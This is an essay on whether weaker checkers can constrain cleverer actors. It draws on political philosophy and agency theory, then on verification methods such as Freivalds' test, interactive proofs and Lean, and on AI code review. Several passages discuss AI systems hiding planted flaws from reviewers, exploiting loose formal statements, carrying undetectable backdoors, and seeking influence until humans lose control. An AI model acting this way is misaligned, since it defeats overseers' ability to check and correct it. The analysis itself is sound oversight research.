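# How Weaker Institutions Can Constrain Smarter Actors: Verification, Burdens of Proof, Advocacy, Rules and Chokepoints

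## Why a check might need matched wits, and how one could do without them

Modern societies depend on people who supervise others more expert than themselves. Judges rule on engineering disputes, legislators oversee central bankers, and company directors sign accounts they could not have drawn up. Lawyers, economists and political theorists have studied these arrangements mostly separately, under headings such as evidence, agency and accountability. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have recently taken up a harder version of the problem, asking whether people could keep control of systems that outthink all of them. The answer depends largely on how a supervisor constrains an expert, and on whether the supervisor must be nearly as clever as the expert to do so.

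Suppose a householder hires a builder to replace a roof. The builder knows which timbers are sound, which nails will rust and which corners nobody will look at. The householder knows none of this, but holds back part of the price until the roof has lasted a winter. If it leaks during that time, the builder either repairs it or loses the money.

That arrangement is a check, which detects, blocks or penalises conduct by someone who might otherwise do harm. The builder is the actor, meaning the person, firm or AI system that the check constrains. The householder is the checker, the less capable party who applies it. The capability gap is how far the actor's ability to reason, plan and persuade exceeds the checker's, and here it is wide. The check still works because a leak shows on the ceiling and the householder still holds the money. Each of these is a structural asymmetry, a feature of the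 task or the rules that favours the checker however clever the actor is. The protection is incomplete, because some faults take ten years to show and the builder knows which ones.

### The case for rough equality

Philosophers have long doubted that restraint works between unequals. But they did not all mean the same thing by equality, which matters when the gap is mainly in intelligence.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes observed that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by secret plotting or by joining with others who face the same danger. He thought people were even more equal in mind than in strength, leaving aside science, which few people have and only in a few things. He argued that prudence is just experience, which people gain equally when they spend equal time on the same matters. Since nobody can be safe for long by his own strength or wit, everyone has a reason to give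 up the right to do as he likes, provided that others do so too, and to live under a common power that holds them all to it.

The equality in Hobbes's argument is mostly an equal ability to kill. *Equality in Hobbes with Reference to Aristotle* (1976) explains that Aristotle divided people by mental power into those fit to take part in government and those who were natural slaves. Hobbes treated such differences as unimportant for politics, and in *De Cive* he reasoned that people who can do the greatest thing to one another, namely kill, are equals. People can be equal in this sense despite a large difference in intellect, as long as the cleverer one is mortal and within reach. But killing someone through a plot or an alliance takes some wit relative to the victim's. Someone who foresaw every plot would no longer be equal in Hobbes's sense, even if he could be wounded as easily as anyone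 else, and neither would someone who could gain a lifetime's experience in a week.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined a species living among us that could reason, but was so much weaker in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thought humanity would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not, because rules of justice exist because they are useful, and ignoring them would not inconvenience us. The creatures would own things only with our permission. Our dealings with them could not count as society, "which supposes a degree of equality", and our kindness would be their only check on us. If an AI system far enough exceeded human ability, people would be in the position of the weaker species.

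Hume's own examples don't all fit the thought experiment neatly. He applied it to animals without hesitation, but he wrote only that European colonists' superiority had "tempted us to imagine" the same relation to the Indians. In his account, women in many nations lived in something like slavery, and men had the united strength to keep them there. Yet women were commonly able to break up the men's alliance and win a share in the rights of society. This suggests that a weaker party can do a good deal when the stronger party is several people who may fall out.

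The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the thesis its most careful form in *Laws and Morals*, the ninth chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He listed "approximate equality" among the facts that explain why legal systems have the content they do. On this view, nobody is so much more powerful than others that he can dominate them without help for more than a short period. Hart granted that people differ in strength and "even more in intellectual capacity", but thought this did not upset the law because even the strongest must sleep. Sanctions work, he argued, because the people who would keep the rules voluntarily are together normally stronger than any likely combination of people who would break them. If some people were vastly more powerful than the rest, punishing them would fail and be at least as dangerous as the conduct it was meant to stop. The weak would then submit to the strong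 on the best terms they could get. Hart saw this in international affairs, where for centuries states of very unequal strength had kept law to matters that touched no vital interest.

Hart's condition compares coalitions, so it allows individuals to differ. A society with one genius among a million citizens who agree about the rules easily meets the condition, but it would not if the genius could divide the citizens or do without sleep.

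Hobbes and Hart tied restraint to power, and intellect mattered only so far as it brings power. Rost (2026), who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, explicitly defends the claim that checks need matched minds as such. On this view, they presuppose cognitive parity (rough equality of intellectual ability between actor and checker). In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, he argues that theorists of government have always assumed a rough parity of mental architecture between governors and governed, and never had to say so because it always held. He finds the assumption in three standard theories. John Rawls required that citizens be able to follow the reasons that justify political power. Philip Pettit defined freedom in a way that requires people to recognise arbitrary interference in order to contest it. Joseph Raz was more permissive and let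 people accept an authority whose reasoning they could not reconstruct, but they still had to be able to judge its record.

Rost's clearest example of a check that works is the oversight of central banks. Legislators know less about monetary economics than the bankers do, but they can see whether inflation met its target, question the bank's leaders in hearings with the help of staff economists, and replace those leaders through the appointments process. He compared this with an imagined AI system, far more capable than any human institution, that holds limited authority over something like treaty compliance. Its overseers might see results without being able to tell what had caused them. The system could anticipate and shape the measures they used to judge it. They might be unable to understand its reasoning even if they could see every internal step. Rost calls this last condition incomprehensibility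 and distinguishes it from opacity, which better tools or fuller disclosure could fix. He classes *State v. Loomis* (2016) as a case of opacity, because the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score whose developer kept its workings a trade secret.

As a general law about checks, the argument is weaker than it looks. Rost calls a gap "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the actor well enough to sustain the usual mechanisms, so those mechanisms fail there almost by definition. This leaves open how wide the gap must be for each mechanism to fail. Rost does answer a related objection, that a standard built from democratic theory was bound to condemn an incomprehensible ruler. He points out that the standard produces mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks largely passing on accountability and algorithmic sentencing partly failing on legitimacy. Those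 results show that the standard can distinguish one narrow gap from another, but they are not evidence about wide gaps. His central bank example can also be used against his argument, because a legislator needs very little economics to see that inflation is at 9 per cent when the target was 2, provided that the bank does not compile the figure.

### Knaves and perfectly rational agents

The rival tradition tries to design institutions so that the quality of the people in them matters little. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), Hume reported a maxim among political writers that whoever designs a constitution should assume every man is a knave who pursues only his private interest, and should make that interest serve the public. He thought the maxim was false as a description of people but sound as a rule for design, because without it people could rely only on the good will of their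 rulers, which he considered no security at all.

Hume's example is the House of Commons. It alone could grant money, and he thought it could have used that right to strip the crown of its powers one after another, with no other body strong enough to stop it. The Commons held back because seizing power would have gone against the interest of most members, to whom the crown had many offices to give. Nobody had to outthink the Commons for this to work, and shrewder members would only have seen their interest more clearly. But in his last paragraph Hume concedes that unequal ability could still upset the balance. The same royal powers may be too great under one king and too small under another, he wrote, because kings differ in ambition, capacity and courage. He thought checks worked more regularly in republics, where the members of large assemblies are "nearly equal in capacity and virtue".

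Economists have since modeled the knave mathematically. A principal hires an agent, who knows things the principal does not and whose actions the principal cannot fully see. The agent can use this to earn more than the minimum needed to secure the work, and the surplus is called an agency rent. Agency failure is the part of the hoped-for result that the principal never gets. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a 2019 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson applied this research to a worry raised by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals so effectively that people no longer steer events as they intend, while some systems seek influence until people lose control of them. Hanson read him as claiming that smarter agents leave their principals worse off, and catastrophically so, and found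 no support for that in the research. Economists had identified many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden information, noisy results, agents with few substitutes and agents who collude, but not greater intelligence. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, which are as clever as agents can be, and the losses are still modest. Hanson doubted that a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to manage the kingdom would do worse by choosing abler ones.

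Suppose that careful work on the roof costs the builder an extra £1,000 and gives a 90 per cent chance that it won't leak in its first winter, while careless work gives 50 per cent. The householder cannot watch the work but can promise a bonus if the roof doesn't leak. Care raises the chance of the bonus by 40 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least £1,000 / 0.4 = £2,500 to make care worthwhile. With that bonus, a careful builder expects 0.9 × £2,500 − £1,000 = £1,250 on top of the basic price, which is the agency rent. In general, if care costs *c* and the chances of success are *p* with care and *q* without, the bonus is *c*/(*p* − *q*) and the rent is *qc*/(*p* − *q*). Neither formula includes the builder's intelligence, because he needs only enough sense to compare two options.

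Critics of Hanson's argument have attacked the assumptions in economists' models. Almost no model has a principal who is less rational than the agent. Economists have had little reason to write one, and when they do study parties of unequal rationality, the less rational one is more often a customer or worker dealing with a capable firm. The literature that is supposed to settle the dispute therefore barely covers the case in question.

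Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Suppose the builder has a third option, a £100 sealant that keeps even a carelessly done roof dry for exactly one winter. He uses it, collects the £2,500 and clears £2,400, compared with £1,250 if he had taken care. The householder has paid a bonus for a roof that fails in its second year, having done the arithmetic correctly but without knowing about the sealant. Economists call this condition unawareness. In the few models that include it, the agent gains from the trick and the principal loses, as one would expect. But that result follows almost directly from the assumption, so these models don't show how many unforeseen actions a cleverer agent would find, which is what the two sides disagree about.

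The remaining assumption is that a court will enforce whatever the parties sign. This is reasonable for people under a working legal system, but it assumes away the problem if the worry is about an actor that no court could hold to its word. A decent reply is that people would stop dealing with such an actor once they noticed that they could not enforce their contracts with it, though they would have to notice in time.

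Hanson placed the burden of argument on those who say that AI differs from every agent studied so far. His position has some force even on unawareness, because employers often fail to foresee their employees' tricks and firms survive it. Anyone who expects ruin from AI should therefore explain why its surprises would be much larger. That is fair, but Christiano's story does not need large rents. Agents can save rents of ordinary size, and the harm can come later and outside any contract. If an employee spends her savings on a gun and shoots her employer, the loss will not appear in any model of wages. The young monarch is also a worse example than it first seems, because the child is not alone with the minister. A treacherous minister has to reckon with generals, relatives and other ministers about as able as himself, and they are the ones who would catch him. The example would not be reassuring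 if the child had only one brilliant adult and nobody else.

Hanson is partly right. If the checker knows everything the actor could do and controls the reward, a cleverer actor puts the checker at no greater disadvantage.

### Observing, judging, enforcing

A check has three steps. Someone has to observe what the actor did or what came of it, someone has to judge whether that falls short, and someone has to enforce the consequence. (Mark Bovens's division of accountability into transparency, answerability and sanctionability, which Rost uses, is similar.) The check fails if any step fails. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the check succeeds about 73% of the time. If a persuasive actor reduces the success rate of judging to 10% and the other two steps stay at 90%, the check succeeds only about 8% of the time, and perfecting those two steps would only raise that to 10%.

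Observing an actor is a contest of wits when the actor produces the evidence. A builder knows which joints the plaster will cover, and a firm keeps its own books. An actor who has studied the checker's habits can hide things even better. Intelligence helps much less when the actor's conduct leaves a trace that the actor doesn't control, such as damp on a ceiling.

Judging gives a clever actor the most room to exploit a check, because it involves argument. The builder may blame the stain on condensation, and he may be right. A householder who cannot tell needs a surveyor who is honest and nearly as knowledgeable as the builder, so the parity problem now applies to the surveyor. The householder could instead write into the contract that any damp patch wider than a hand counts as a leak. That ends most of the argument, but it sometimes penalises a builder for condensation.

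Enforcing a penalty can take more than force, because an actor can move assets out of reach, become too useful to dismiss, or persuade whoever has to carry out the penalty. The Roman dictatorship depended almost entirely on enforcement. In an emergency the Senate could give one man full authority for at most six months, and any Roman could tell when his time was up, but he still had to leave. Cincinnatus, whom Rost cites, took the office in 458 BC, settled the military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost attributes this restraint to the expectations of the community the dictator belonged to and the political consequences of refusing, and notes that emergency powers have tended to grow and persist when such pressures weaken. The householder is better placed than the Senate was, because the householder can enforce the penalty by continuing to withhold payment.

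### Games that a genius cannot win

In noughts and crosses, two players take turns marking one of nine squares, and the first to get three in a row wins. If both play correctly, the game is a draw. The rules for never losing fit on a postcard, and a child who follows them will draw with a genius. For example, if your opponent opens in a corner, you take the centre, and your opponent then takes the opposite corner, you must reply on an edge square, because replying in a corner lets your opponent force a win.

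Tic-tac-toe saturates, meaning that beyond a certain point more intelligence no longer improves a player's results. It reaches that point early because the game is so small. There are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares (9 × 8 × 7 and so on down to 1), and many are rotations or mirror images of one another. Chess is so much larger that no human player has come near the point where more skill stops helping. Saturation protects only players who have reached the minimum level of skill, however, so a child who has not learned the edge-square reply will lose to anyone who has.

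The builder with two options was playing a saturated game, and so are the perfectly rational agents in economists' models. Those agents pick the best action on a fixed list, which a moderately sensible agent would also have found. The sealant was an option outside the game. Noughts and crosses has such options too, if the genius can persuade the child that diagonals don't count, or offer sweets for a blunder. Whether a check saturates depends on how small the game is and on how well the players can be kept within it. A checker can sometimes guard against outside options without knowing what they are. A householder who withholds payment for ten winters defeats the one-winter sealant without having heard of it, though few builders would take the job on those terms.

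## Checking an answer one could not have found

A child can hold a genius to a draw at noughts and crosses because the game is small. Some enormous tasks also protect the weaker side, because checking an answer (verification) takes far less work than finding one (generation).

Suppose a university has to fit 200 exams into ten time slots. Each of its 5,000 students sits six exams, and no student can have two at once. There are 10²⁰⁰ ways to assign exams to slots, too many to try. Good methods avoid most of that search, but no known method stays fast on every case as the number of exams grows. Checking a finished timetable is easy. Each student's six exams make 15 pairs, so the check takes 75,000 comparisons, which a laptop finishes in well under a second. If no student has a clash, the timetable works, no matter who made it or how.

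Computer scientists place this problem in a class called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every true "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the question is whether a clash-free timetable exists, and the evidence is the timetable. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without being given such evidence. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers are harder to find than to check, but nobody has proved it.

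The definition guarantees evidence only for "yes" answers. A scheduler who reports that no clash-free timetable exists may have no short proof to show the clerk, who must then trust the scheduler or do the search himself. The claim that a program has no security hole is similar, because it rules out every possible attack.

### Random questions

Sometimes the obvious way to check an answer is to redo the whole job, but a checker can avoid most of that work by asking random questions. Take two matrices (tables of numbers) with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns each. Their product has 100 million entries, and the schoolbook method uses 10,000 multiplications for each, or 1 trillion in total. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a claimed product with far less computation.

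To test a claim that C is the product of matrices A and B, the checker tosses a coin 10,000 times to make a random column *r* of 0s and 1s. The checker computes B*r*, multiplies A by the result, and separately computes C*r*. If C is the product, the two final columns always agree. Each of these three multiplications by a column takes 100 million multiplications of individual numbers, so a round takes 300 million and 20 rounds take 6 billion, less than 1 per cent of the schoolbook figure.

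For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the claimed product C has 51 in place of 50. If *r* is (1, 1), multiplying it by B and then by A gives (41, 93), while C*r* is (41, 94), so the check detects the error. It also detects the error if *r* is (0, 1). If *r* is (1, 0) or (0, 0), the wrong entry is multiplied by zero and the error goes undetected. Each round therefore catches this error half the time.

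The same holds for any error in a matrix of any size. If C is wrong, then D, the difference between C and the true product, has a non-zero entry somewhere, say in row *i* and column *j*. Row *i* of D*r* is that entry times *r*ⱼ, plus terms that depend on the other coin tosses. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one of the two possible values of *r*ⱼ can make the total zero. A wrong product therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and 20 independent rounds with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576.

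This argument doesn't depend on who supplied C. Computer scientists call a procedure sound if it accepts a false claim only with a small, known probability, whoever makes the claim. Soundness is a very pure form of structural asymmetry, but it holds here only if the actor doesn't know the coin tosses before committing to C. Someone who knew that *r* would be (1, 0) could write anything in the second column and still pass. The checker therefore has to toss the coins after receiving the answer, on equipment that the actor doesn't control.

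### Questioning a prover of unlimited ability

A colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she can always answer correctly. If they don't, she can only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is below one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he is confident that the balls differ, although he still can't see any difference.

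Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced a general version of this exchange, the interactive proof, in the 1980s. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a checker who can do only a polynomial amount of work and toss coins in private. An honest prover must have a high probability of convincing the checker of any true claim, and no prover, whatever its strategy, may have more than a low probability of convincing it of a false one.

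In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that such a checker can confirm the answer to every question in a class called PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether a player can force a win from a given position in Hex, a board game where each side tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. A full winning strategy must cover every possible reply, so it can be far too long to write down. Computer scientists write the result as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of questions with interactive proofs.

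The method turns the claim into one about the sum of a formula's values. A prover who lies about the sum must defend that lie with another, and so on, until he tells one that the checker can test alone. For example, if *x* and *y* can each be 0 or 1, the formula *g*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + 3*xy* + *y* takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 6, which add up to 9. Suppose a prover claims that the sum is 10.

- The checker asks for the total as a function of *x*, with *y* already summed over 0 and 1. The true function is 7*x* + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 9, and the prover needs 10. He sends 8*x* + 1, which gives 1 + 9.
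- The checker picks a random value for *x*, say 5. The prover's function gives 41 there, and the truth is 36. To defend 41 he has to describe how the formula behaves in *y* when *x* is 5. The truth is 10 + 16*y*, and he sends 10 + 21*y*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 41.
- The checker picks a random value for *y*, say 3. The prover's function gives 73. The checker now has a number for each variable and works out *g*(5, 3) = 58 unaided, and the prover has lost.

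He would have escaped detection only if the checker had happened to pick a value at which a false function agrees with the true one. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the checker picks at random from a million values, the chance of escape over both rounds is at most two in a million. Adding up a formula with 100 variables directly would take about 10³⁰ evaluations, but the exchange takes only 100 rounds. Shamir's proof uses a more elaborate version of the same idea.

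This guarantee holds however intelligent the opponent is, which no court or auditor could promise. But it covers only exact mathematical statements, and most of what regulators and buyers want to know is not in that form. Even when a statement is true, a real prover may lack the computing power to defend it. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, is an attempt to extend the idea to long arguments in ordinary language.

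Digital signatures give a weaker guarantee, because they rely on the actor's limits. A signer uses a secret key to turn a message into a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message. In the widely used RSA scheme, the secret key is derived from two large prime numbers, and the public key contains their product. The best known way to forge a signature without stealing the key is to recover the primes from the product. Cryptographers consider that infeasible on ordinary computers for products of 600 digits or more, because decades of research have not found a fast method, but nobody has proved that none exists. A large enough quantum computer could do it, so newer schemes rely on other mathematical problems.

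So a signature protects a less capable checker from a clever actor, provided that the actor isn't much cleverer than everyone who has tried to break the scheme. AI has begun to test that condition. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that Anthropic had searched for cryptographic weaknesses with its model Claude Mythos Preview and found some, at a cost of $100,000 in computing. Past failures to break the common signature schemes are therefore becoming a worse guide to the future, though this is no reason to think the schemes are about to be broken.

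### Proofs that a small program can check

Mathematicians have long accepted proofs that they could not have found, but they relied on referees, who tire and skip steps. A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, automates part of the referee's job. The author writes the proof in a formal language in which every step applies a stated rule, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. The software or AI system that writes the proof can be huge, faulty or hostile, because the kernel rejects a wrong step whatever its source. People have to trust only the kernel and the machine that runs it, and the kernel is short enough for specialists to read in full.

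They also have to check that the formal statement says what they meant. Suppose someone asks for three whole numbers where the cubes of two add up to the cube of the third. Fermat's Last Theorem rules this out for positive numbers, but if the formal statement doesn't exclude zero, an AI system can return 0, 1 and 1, and the kernel will confirm that 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A smarter actor is more likely to find such a gap, so this part of the check still depends on human care. The reader needs to understand the statement and every definition it uses, but not the proof.

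OpenAI tried this on a large scale on 6 October 2026, when it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from about 4,000 problems and formed 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes with consequences or alternative proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean versions, which leaves more than 200 families that depend on human readers.

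The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had broken an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. A kernel catches such mistakes. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reported that OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. A kernel would not have caught a bad citation, or a hypothesis so strong that the theorem covers few cases. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reported that a company representative told Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification.

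Formal checking does narrow what people have to judge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) described research-level proofs as hard to confirm without expert review. By August, for *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI's staff had helped to formalise the machine's proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. In September OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mint reported that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17, about a fifth as long, to formalise and verify it.

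Someone can know that a theorem is true without understanding it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician described a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved, but thought the paper so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor. He could still have relied on the theorem if the paper had included a Lean proof. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted also held that machine-made arguments do not remove the need for human understanding and collective checking.

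### Is checking easier in general?

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want), thinks that examples like these are a biased sample. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he pointed out that NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so examples from NP show only that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy. His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts. Alan Turing proved this in 1936, and Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* explains his argument. In outline, if such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts.

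One commenter replied that a buyer doesn't have to accept an arbitrary program. If he asks for a tall pile of sand and gets one that clears the mark by a millionth of an inch, he can ask for more sand instead of buying a finer ruler. Likewise, if he asks for a halting program and gets a baffling one, he can tell the programmer to try again. Another commenter argued that verification in complexity theory means checking a proof that comes with the answer, and that the programmer in the example had not supplied one.

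Another example from the same discussion shows why a proof is needed. Anyone can make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two large primes. A buyer who sees only the product has to factor it to check it, and RSA signatures rely on that task being hard. If the seller must also hand over the two primes, the buyer can multiply them and quickly test that each is prime. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato proved a related result for software in *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*. Finding true statements about programs and checking proposed ones both run into limits of the kind Turing found, but finding them is still harder.

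A buyer who sends back every answer they can't follow will reject good answers along with bad ones. Wentworth raised a more serious problem in the comments, which is that an actor who wants to deceive will look for a program that seems obviously fine but isn't, and the buyer won't think to send it back. He added that refereeing a paper is easier than writing one only because referees may miss things, and that almost nobody would feel competent to referee if missing an error meant death. The commenter answered that nobody would write papers under that threat either, and that handing work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching a flaw.

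Whether a meaningful chance of catching a flaw is enough depends on what happens after a catch. Suppose a reviewer spots 90 per cent of planted flaws. A contractor who loses the client the first time he is caught has a 10 per cent chance of getting his first flaw through. An AI system that its owners correct and send back to work after each catch has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one flaw through in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰). This hardly matters if the flaw is a spelling mistake in a manual, but 90 per cent is far too low if a single flaw could be catastrophic.

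The commenter's best point was that a checker can have help. It is very hard to tell whether code contains a security hole, but usually easy to confirm one that someone else points out, so a second AI system could search for holes and a person could judge its findings. He had looked at entries to a contest for writing innocent-looking programs that do harm, and found that laypeople could easily recognise the tricks once they were explained. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice harder cases even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. For software, the commenter had a good answer, which was that whoever claims a hole exists can prove it by attacking the system. But another participant pointed out that people could fix every flaw an AI system reports and still not know whether any remain.

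In a 2024 post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traced most of his disagreement with Paul Christiano to the question of how easy it is to check solutions. On his account, Christiano thinks checking is generally easy, so people can safely delegate most work, including the work of making AI systems safe. Wentworth thinks that a delegator who doesn't know what to look for will get work that is bad in ways he never notices. His evidence is the ordinary goods in his house. He says that close research into any of them will usually turn up flaws that the buyer would have paid to avoid, and that the maker had no reason to fix because buyers don't see them. He puts "approximately-zero probability" on Christiano being basically right, which is surprisingly confident given that he also calls the question very testable but costly to test. A commenter objected that anyone can find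 improvements to anything with enough research, and that his own research into popular products mostly turned up good points he hadn't known about.

### A fridge, some code, a plan and a planted flaw

Suppose two fridges have the same price, but one uses 150 kilowatt-hours more a year. At 25p a unit, that costs £37.50 a year, or about £560 over 15 years. A buyer can read the difference off the energy label or measure it with a cheap meter, but only if he thinks to. Wentworth adds that he could not even write down a test for which fridge is best by his own long-term values. That difficulty has little to do with computing power, since no amount of it can answer a question nobody has stated. Still, the buyer gets a working fridge that he could not have built, the maker has no wish to ruin him, and his loss is limited. Wentworth is right here that checking isn't easy, but Christiano's conclusion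 that delegation works holds, because buying a fridge is far better than building one.

Outsourced code is harder to check because a flaw can affect a single input, and the checker has to cover all of them. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. If a contractor made it misbehave on just one, a billion random tests would find that input with a probability of about 3 in 10³⁰. Freivalds' test avoids this problem because any error in a product changes the outcome for at least half of all possible columns *r*. Ordinary programs rarely have such a property. The buyer can instead demand a machine-checked proof that the code meets a formal specification. Wentworth objects that writing the specification takes at least as much work as writing the code, and that people often don't know precisely enough what they want. His objection is strong for a whole application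 but weak for a sorting routine, since two lines are enough to describe a correctly sorted list.

Suppose an adviser proposes a flood defence programme whose success can't be judged for 30 years. The checker can confirm the sums and see whether the first wall goes up on time. But judging whether the plan will work means considering every possible storm and every response to it, much like judging whether a position in Hex is a forced win. One commenter suggested that deciding whether some actions are the first half of a plan to take over the world might be about as hard as a PSPACE problem. An interactive proof could in principle settle such questions if rivers and governments followed exact rules that we knew, but nobody has such rules. Even hindsight may not help. In a project Wentworth imagined, 100 workers must each get their part right, and after a failure a worker may be unable to tell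 whether his own part was to blame. Breaking the plan into stages with results every year or two would expose an incompetent adviser, but not one who meant to do well until the last stage.

A deliberately planted flaw is the worst case for the checker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) considers firms that pay someone else to train a machine-learning model, such as one that decides on loans. It shows that a dishonest trainer could hide a backdoor in the model, so that anyone with a secret key could get the decision they want by altering an application very slightly. On everything else, the model behaves like an honestly trained one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test that only feeds the model inputs and reads its answers can tell the two apart. For certain training methods, the same holds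 for an inspector who can see the model's entire internal workings. One of the constructions uses digital signatures, so finding the trigger without the key would require forging a signature.

This flaw partly meets the commenter's challenge. Once the keyholder demonstrates it on one application, anyone can see that it exists. But a second AI system that the firm used to look for it would fail too, unless it could break the cryptography. To protect itself, the firm would have to train the model in-house, with its own data and random numbers, and so give up much of what it hoped to save by outsourcing.

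### More answers than anyone can read

A sound check doesn't help if nobody has time to run it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time and experience. Suppose a piece of work costs £100 to produce and £20 to check, and AI cuts the production cost to £1. Checking then rises from 17 per cent of the total cost to 95 per cent, and output can grow only as fast as people can check it or are willing to skip the check.

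Their model sorts work into four zones by whether it is cheap to automate and affordable to verify.

| | Affordable to verify | Not affordable to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial | Runaway risk |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan | Pure tacit |

In the runaway-risk zone, a firm gains by using unchecked work because it keeps the profit while others share the harm. The paper predicts that the supply of checkers will also shrink, because AI takes over the routine work that turns beginners into experts, and experts create the records that train their replacements. It also warns that using AI to check AI gives false confidence if both systems have the same blind spots.

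The model understates what verification can do in one respect. Freivalds' test and Lean's kernel run on computers and get cheaper as computing does. Apart from reading the statements, checking a thousand formal proofs takes hardly more human time than checking one. The human limit applies where somebody has to exercise judgement, and code review is a good place to look for it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. He measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90 per cent of pull requests and output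 per developer had roughly doubled. Total volume had grown 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

The share of changes that at least one human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviews with a written comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent of changes. The other human reviews were silent approvals, which stayed at about half of all changes. Because the total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, the number that got a written human comment rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level (0.21 × 3.1 against 0.39), close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. This fits the claim that careful human checking grows only as fast as the number of people doing it.

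The predicted harm did not show up. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that such measures miss many defects and the slow decay of code that nobody understands. The company was also an unusually keen adopter with no limit on AI spending, so they treat its gains as an upper bound, and the increase in code is probably smaller elsewhere.

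If quality held up, either the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch or the old human reviews had not caught much. We can't tell which from the data. We would learn little either way about how well reviewers catch deliberate flaws, since, as far as anyone knows, nobody at the company was trying to hide one. Some firms have already gone further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites the software company StrongDM's instructions to its AI agents, which forbid human review of code altogether. It also warns that the growing review load can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

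He and colleagues advise firms to set targets for the depth of review as well as for output, and to decide in advance which changes may skip human review. This is sensible advice when authors are honest, but a dishonest author could learn which changes those are and hide a flaw in one of them.

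## Random audits and records that must balance

Tax authorities have never had enough staff to read every return closely. They examine a few, fine the people they catch, and hope this deters the rest. The economist Gary Becker's 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted in 1974) gives the standard account of why this can work. Someone tempted to cheat compares the gain with the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

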